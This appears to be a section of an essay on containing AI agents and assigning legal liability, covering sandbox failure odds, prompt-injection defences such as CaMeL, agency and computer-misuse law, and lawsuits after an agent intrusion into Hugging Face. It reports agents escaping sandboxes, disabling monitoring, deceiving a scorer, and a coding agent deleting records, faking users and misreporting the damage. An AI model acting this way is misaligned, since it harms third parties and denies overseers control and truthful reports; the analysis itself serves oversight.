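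A government security institute spent five months designing, building and securing this network, but a setup error still gave the models more access than it intended. OpenAI and Anthropic's testing partner had also made mistakes over access earlier in the year. Such mistakes are evidently normal, so a company should plan for them.

A well-built sandbox would probably be harder for these models to escape than Zero Energy suggests. A sandbox has to do very little, while a company's network has to let many people do many different jobs. That makes it easier for a sandbox to follow the first of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, which is to keep a protection mechanism small and simple so that people can inspect it line by line.

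### How rare failures add up

Even a very good barrier can fail if enough agents test it. If each run has a probability *p* of breaking a limit, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one breach in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Suppose that one run in 1,000 breaks a limit:

- In 100 runs, the chance of at least one breach is about 10%.
- In 1,000 runs, it is about 63%.
- In 5,000 runs, it is about 99%, and the company should expect around five breaches.

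OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on a single test in July, so 5,000 runs is not a large number. To reduce the chance of any breach in 5,000 runs to 1%, the company would need a failure rate of about one in 500,000 per run. It would need about 1.5 million test runs without a breach to be 95% confident that it had reached that rate.

Real runs are not fully independent, because they share a model and a sandbox. All of them may stay inside if the sandbox is sound, but many may get out together if it has a flaw that the model can find. A breach is therefore somewhat less likely than the formula gives, but larger if it happens, especially if the first agent to get out can tell the others how.

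A second barrier helps a great deal if its failures are unrelated to the first's. If each barrier fails once in 1,000 runs, both fail in only one run in a million, and the chance of a breach in 5,000 runs falls from 99% to about 0.5%. This is a good argument for OpenAI's new rule that two layers of network controls must fail before its riskiest work can reach the internet. But the failures may well be related, because an agent skilled enough to get through one barrier is more likely than most to get through the next, and one engineer's mistake can open both.

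### Designs that separate data from decisions

An agent that reads emails or web pages is also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text and the model may follow them. This can happen because a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as the same kind of text. Since 2025, several groups have tried to prevent prompt injection by changing the software around the model instead of training the model to resist it.

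Beurer-Kellner and colleagues described a range of such designs in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025). Their guiding idea is that text an agent reads from an untrusted source should not be able to trigger any action with serious consequences. In the strictest design, the model only matches the user's request to an action on a fixed list and never sees the action's result. This could work for a customer-service agent but not for a research agent.

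Debenedetti and colleagues proposed a more flexible system, CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Suppose that a user asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. CaMeL deals with the request in stages:

1. One model reads only the user's request and writes a short program: open the notes, find the address and the document's name, and send the document.
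2. A second model reads the notes and extracts the two details. It has no tools, so an order hidden in the notes cannot make it do anything.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps track of where each piece of information came from.
4. Before each action, the software checks a set of rules, such as who may receive this document.

Without the last check, somebody who can edit the notes could replace Bob's address with their own and receive the document, even though the program followed the right steps. CaMeL is close to what Saltzer and Schroeder recommended, because the model that reads untrusted text has almost no privileges and the software checks every action.

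CaMeL made the agent moderately less useful. On AgentDojo, a set of tasks in areas such as email, banking and travel, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. A user would therefore lose about one in twelve of the tasks the agent could otherwise do.

Restricting access reduces performance more for an agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. It normally decides each step after seeing the result of the last, so it is hard to stop what it sees from influencing what it does. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), Foerster and colleagues addressed this by having a model write a complete plan in advance, with branches for what might appear on the screen. Their design kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks. An attacker could still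 alter what was on the screen to steer the agent down the wrong branch of its plan.

These figures come from different tests, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the weakness in the API argument. Separating data from decisions involves a fairly small tradeoff when an agent works through well-defined functions, but a large one when it can use a computer as a person would.

The designs also address only part of what went wrong in 2026. They protect an agent from outsiders who want to misdirect it, but they trust the model that makes the plan. In Anthropic's tests, the models came up with the attacks themselves, without any instructions planted by an outsider. Rules that software checks before every action could still have helped, if someone had written one that covered the attack. The designs are more directly relevant to the OpenAI agent that took another agent's "GO" as permission to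 continue, because untrusted text influenced what that agent did.

### Whether companies can simply grant less access

Desai could accept all of this and reply that a company can always grant an agent less access. That is literally true, since a company can grant none at all, but the important question is how much useful work the agent can still do.

Companies can often restrict an agent's access in their own tests and keep nearly all of the tests' usefulness. The UK institute's December test is good evidence for this, because it kept the internet off throughout and still measured hacking skills that no earlier model had shown. In its summer tests, the institute had given models open internet access, and a real software maintainer had to deal with the consequences. Some evaluations need the internet, but a company that runs a hacking test with a live connection should have to explain why.

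In products, less access usually makes an agent less useful, since nobody can list in advance everything a job such as research will require. One solution is to vary the access by step. For example, Orion can look at every online shop but needs Marla's approval to spend money. This works well if the agent asks rarely, but a person who has to approve fifty requests a day will soon approve them without reading them.

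Lampson's less demanding approach of accepting some failures and limiting the damage is probably more practical. If 5,000 customers each give an agent a card with a $500 limit, and one agent in 1,000 misuses it, the expected total loss is at most $2,500. A company could similarly limit how many emails an agent can delete in an hour. Such limits help outsiders much less, because a cap on Marla's spending doesn't protect a company whose server her agent breaks into.

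Users, as well as the companies, decide how much access an agent gets. OpenClaw had two million weekly users before OpenAI bought it, according to Desai and Riedl, and each of them chose how much of their email, files and command line to give it access to.

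## Who is responsible for what an agent does

A customer who lets an agent into their email risks their own messages. When an agent harms a stranger, somebody has to decide whether the customer, the company behind the agent or the stranger bears the loss. Desai's point about blame is easiest to defend in such cases, because the law sometimes makes people pay for harm they could not have prevented. A firm that blasts rock near houses, for example, generally has to pay for the damage even if it took every precaution. A court could likewise make a company pay for harm its agent caused, even if nobody knows how to make agents behave as intended.

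### Principal, agent and third party

Agency law covers people who act for others. A principal asks an agent to act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent agrees. When a gallery owner sends an assistant to buy a painting, the owner is the principal, the assistant is the agent and the seller is a third party.

If the assistant has authority to buy and says who the owner is, the contract is between the owner and the seller. If the assistant hides the owner's identity, the seller can also hold the assistant to the deal, because the seller had no chance to check whether the owner could pay. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* explains that this gives human agents a good reason to disclose whom they represent.

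The law also penalises agents who exceed their authority. In Riedl and Desai's version of the courier example, the assistant is allowed to spend up to $100 but spends $150. The assistant owes the extra $50 if that spending was unauthorised.

Software cannot owe a debt. It has no money, and it does not worry about losing its job or going to prison. Developers give models low scores for bad behaviour in training, but Desai and Riedl warn against treating a low score as pain. The score changes the model without giving it anything to lose. Agency law also requires an agent to consent to working for somebody, which software cannot do.

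Desai and Riedl want people to remain responsible, and they worry that treating software as a legal person would help companies avoid liability. After Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could get a discount, the airline suggested to a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument, which would have left the customer with a claim against a program that had no money.

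Desai and Riedl's proposals do less to help a stranger whose server an agent breaks into. They think product liability, the law on defective products, probably suits such harm better than agency law, but note that software companies have often managed to disclaim liability. They also suggest that a statute could protect companies that passed rigorous tests. Applying such a statute to agents would be risky, since a good test record does not show that an agent is safe, and the victim would bear the loss whenever the tests missed something.

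### Making people answer for software without intentions

Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, agrees that penalties do not work on software and explains why it would be unwise to build agents that respond to them. A developer could try to build an agent that valued its own money, but the agent would have a conflict of interest with its user. An agent that valued its own freedom would have a reason to resist being switched off.

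Kolt, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, also thinks that AI agents often do harm because they are incompetent, whereas human agents often do it because they are disloyal. The 2026 break-ins don't fit this well, because the agents were very competent at breaking in, which nobody wanted them to do.

A principal's liability for an agent's wrongdoing usually depends on how much control the principal has. Kolt's most useful warning is that if courts applied this rule to AI without thinking, a company could escape liability by failing to control its agents. Kolt would instead look at who was best able to prevent the harm and to pay for it. For the Hugging Face intrusion, that was clearly OpenAI. For the cancelled gym reservation, it was probably the company that supplied the assistant, although the gym could also have fixed its booking system.

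In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, the Yale law professors Ayres and Balkin (2024) address a different gap in the law. Many laws apply only to somebody who had a certain intention. If an AI program has no intentions, a company might avoid those laws by having a program do what an employee would otherwise have done. They argue that nobody should get a lower duty of care this way. They propose that the law presume that a program intends the foreseeable consequences of its actions, and hold the people who design and use the program to a standard of reasonable care.

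They point out that the law often makes liability depend on intention in order to protect human freedom. For instance, American law makes it hard to sue somebody for defaming a public figure, so that people are not afraid to speak. A program has no such fear, but the people who run it have freedom to lose, so the argument is stronger for compensation than for criminal law. A careless engineer should not go to prison as if they had planned a burglary.

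Desai and Riedl object to saying that programs "intend" things, because it encourages readers to credit software with human abilities. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, since Ayres and Balkin also say that the responsible parties are always human. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) propose factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI's conduct as intentional without making the AI a legal person.

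In practice, an AI agent rarely has just one principal. Cheong, Hua and colleagues point out in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that one company may train the model, another may host it and a third may build the product, before a customer gives the agent instructions. If the agent then does damage, a victim without access to the records can't easily tell whether one of the companies was careless or took a calculated risk. Cheong and colleagues suggest that courts could presume fault when the defendant holds the evidence.

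This difficulty is smaller when a company tests its own model. OpenAI trained the models that attacked Hugging Face, ran them, and built the sandbox they escaped from. But Anthropic and Meta had an outside partner, Irregular, run the tests that went wrong, so each could try to pass some of the blame to Irregular.

Responsibility is also harder to settle when the user tried to set limits. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) describes an investor who was building a database with a coding agent from Replit. He wrote his main restrictions in capital letters. On the ninth day the agent deleted 1,206 records of executives, invented 4,000 users to cover the damage, and wrongly told him that the data was unrecoverable. Huang argues that a person can approve dozens of individual steps without meaningfully authorising the result. That is a good reason not to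 put all the blame on a user who clicked "yes" 47 times, but a weaker excuse for a company that designed the system to ask for approval in that way.

### One break-in under three rules

Suppose a company tells an agent to hack a practice server. The agent gets onto the internet through a package service and breaks into a stranger's system, causing $2 million in damage. Nobody at the company told it to do this or knew it was happening.

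Under negligence, the company pays if it failed to take reasonable care. One way to judge this is a formula that the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, which compares the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent. Suppose that removing the package service would have delayed the test at a cost of $20,000:

- If the chance of a break-in was 2%, the expected harm was 0.02 × $2 million = $40,000. The precaution was worth taking, so the company was negligent.
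- If the chance was 0.5%, the expected harm was $10,000. Skipping the precaution was reasonable, and the stranger bears the $2 million loss.

Under strict liability, the company pays in both cases, because liability depends only on whether its activity caused the harm. This is simpler for the victim and gives the company a reason to look for precautions that no court would have thought of. It could also discourage useful safety tests, although a company that can't afford to pay for the damage a test might cause probably shouldn't connect the test to the internet.

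Courts rarely have such exact numbers, and a negligence case would probably depend on whether the company could have foreseen the break-in. The blog post *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* cites a warning in the paper that introduced ExploitGym, the hacking test in the July incident. GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags in that study, but 90 of them did not count because the model had used a different vulnerability from the one it was assigned. Some of the paper's authors worked at OpenAI.

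Using the wrong flaw in a practice program is much less serious than attacking another company, so this warning would not settle the matter. But OpenAI had also seen agents get onto the internet in May, and a company that builds a sandbox for a hacking agent has evidently foreseen that the agent might reach something outside it.

Computer-misuse law is the hardest of the three to apply. The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) suggest in their 3 August legal alert, *AI Gone Rogue*, that prosecutors could use another part of the statute, which covers a person who "recklessly causes damage". They argue that a company might be reckless if it disabled safeguards on a capable hacking model and left the model with a route to the internet.

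The problem with this theory is that the provision requires intentional access. As Cohen and colleagues quote it, it applies to somebody who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation and then recklessly causes damage. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended its agents to enter Hugging Face's servers, and recklessness about the access is not enough.

Both of their precedents are weakened because the defendant meant to gain access. An appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Tappan Morris for releasing the 1988 worm, which he wrote to enter other people's computers but which did more damage than he intended. Another court allowed a claim against Porsche over a remote software update that accidentally damaged a car. A company whose agent breaks into a system that nobody at the company had in mind has a better defence than Morris or Porsche had.

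A 5 August ruling also made such claims look harder to win. According to the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*, Amazon had obtained an injunction against Perplexity in March, but an appeals court found that Amazon was unlikely to succeed in its CFAA claim over the shopping agents' access to customers' accounts. But those agents were acting for human users, so the ruling does not decide what happens when no person wanted the access.

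British law may have a similar gap. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* notes that Parliament passed the Computer Misuse Act in 1990, long before anyone imagined such agents. The law firm asks whether negligently or recklessly releasing a harmful system should be an offence. If Parliament created one, prosecutors could focus on how the company set up its test, without having to find a person who wanted the break-in.

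### Where the word "rogue" could help a defendant

| Rule | What the other side has to show | Could "rogue" help the company? |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The company took too little care against a foreseeable harm | Slightly, if it means that nobody could have expected the behaviour |
| Strict liability | The company's activity caused the harm | No |
| Computer misuse | Somebody intended the unauthorised access | Yes, if it means that no person wanted the access |

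Even in the last row, the facts matter much more than the word "rogue". A company could make the same argument by calling the break-in a malfunction. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) uses "rogue agent" for an agent that may simply be pursuing its assigned goal by methods beyond its authorised scope. A company that used the term in this sense would be admitting that its agent was doing the company's work.

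In a negligence case, the excuse also gets weaker over time. The Independent Tribune points out that the more often agents break into other systems, the easier it is to argue that a company should have expected it. News reports of these break-ins therefore help later victims make that argument.

California has gone further with a new law, Assembly Bill 316, under which a company that developed or used an AI system can't escape liability by blaming the technology. The company can still argue that its conduct did not cause the injury or that others share responsibility.

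The word could matter more if courts treated AI agents like employees. An employer usually has to pay for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their jobs, a doctrine called *respondeat superior*. An employee who breaks into an office to settle a private grudge is usually acting outside that scope, so the employer may not have to pay. A company whose agent had a will of its own could try the same defence.

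Cheong and colleagues doubt that the doctrine fits AI, partly because software has no personal motives for a court to examine. But that is a reason to simplify the doctrine rather than abandon it. If an agent has no purposes of its own, the company can't argue that it was pursuing a private grudge. Desai's claim that only humans go rogue would be useful here. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while trying to pass a test that OpenAI had set them.

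### What authorities and victims did

Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible, according to Mondaq's *When AI becomes the hacker*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, later said that he had no plans to sue, but he still worried about cyberattacks by agents whose creators are not accountable for them. A victim may have many reasons not to sue a much larger company in the same industry, so this is weak evidence of whether Hugging Face had a good case.

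State governments were less forgiving. Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, subpoenaed OpenAI to find out whether its safety controls and oversight had violated consumer-protection law (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*). In early August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records of the breach, including notes that an agent had left itself about escaping its controls (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). California had issued its own subpoena by 5 October (Abdullahi, 2026, *California Subpoenas OpenAI Over AI Cybersecurity Risks*).

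On 16 November, California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the company knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards and misled the public about safety. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta calls the company a "public nuisance", a legal term for something that endangers or obstructs the public. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky practices.

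The state also accuses OpenAI of unfair and unlawful business practices. According to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the state alleges in its complaint that OpenAI officials told Bonta's office they had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information" and some redacted documents. These are allegations in a case only weeks old. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

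California's approach avoids the main difficulty with computer-misuse law. The state's claims are about what OpenAI knew, did and told the public, so Bonta does not need to show that an employee wanted to hack Hugging Face. The complaint also uses "loss of control" as an accusation. A company looks more at fault if it knows it keeps losing control of its agents and keeps running them, although Desai fears that such language makes companies seem helpless.

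OpenAI's reply is a poor defence even if it is true, because if every laboratory has the same problem, California may have a reason to sue the others too. The reply is fairer as a complaint about priorities, since OpenAI published more about its worst incident than Meta or Google did about theirs. Bonta cites OpenAI's own disclosure that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If openness mainly produces evidence for lawsuits, companies will have a reason to publish less, unless the law requires them to report.

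The federal government's main step came in June, before the July incidents, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. It tells the attorney general to prioritise CFAA cases against people who use AI to access computers illegally. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to write down their reasons before lowering any safeguard, because a documented risk assessment can be a defence against a charge of recklessness. The document could also help the other side by showing that the company had foreseen the risk.

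### What companies had to report

Two laws passed before 2026 require AI companies to report some incidents, but neither fits the Hugging Face intrusion neatly.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. As enacted in 2025, the law counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody has reported an injury from the Hugging Face attack. The law also counts a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents did try to deceive a scorer, and the company is the first to judge whether that showed such a risk.

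The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. These include deaths, serious harm to property and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. However, the Act exempts research and testing on a model before it goes on the market. This exemption seems to cover the internal model behind most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but not GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

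Both laws focus on harm that is already severe. This limits the number of trivial reports officials receive, but it can also exclude an intrusion that did little damage, even if it revealed a lot about what the next one might do. A rule requiring a company to report whenever its agent entered someone else's system without permission would be easier to apply. It would also have covered the intrusions in Anthropic's tests that the victims had not noticed.

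### Whether wording shifts the blame

Desai, Fortune and Higgins all suspect that the way people describe these incidents helps the companies. In the National Interest's *When It Comes to AI, Why Is ‘Out of Control’ the Goal?* (2026), Leah Siskind complains that people often portray break-outs as "something that happened to the company". She blames OpenAI, yet she also writes that the agents "went rogue".

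CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) also uses the word "rogue" in its headline. Such examples can't show whether readers would have blamed the company even more without the word.

Ziv Epstein and three colleagues tested this in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (2020) by describing the same event in different words. An artists' collective had made a portrait with AI and sold it for $432,000. The researchers described the AI to some participants as a tool and to others as something closer to an artist. The more human description reduced the responsibility that participants gave to the human artist, but increased the share they gave to the technology's developer.

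If the same holds for accidents, calling an agent rogue might shift blame from the customer who used it to the company that built it. In that case, Desai would be right that the word moves blame, but wrong about who benefits. However, a painting is very different from a cyberattack, and in OpenAI's test the developer and the user were the same company. A better study would show people two accounts of the Hugging Face intrusion that differed only in the word "rogue", and ask how much OpenAI should pay.
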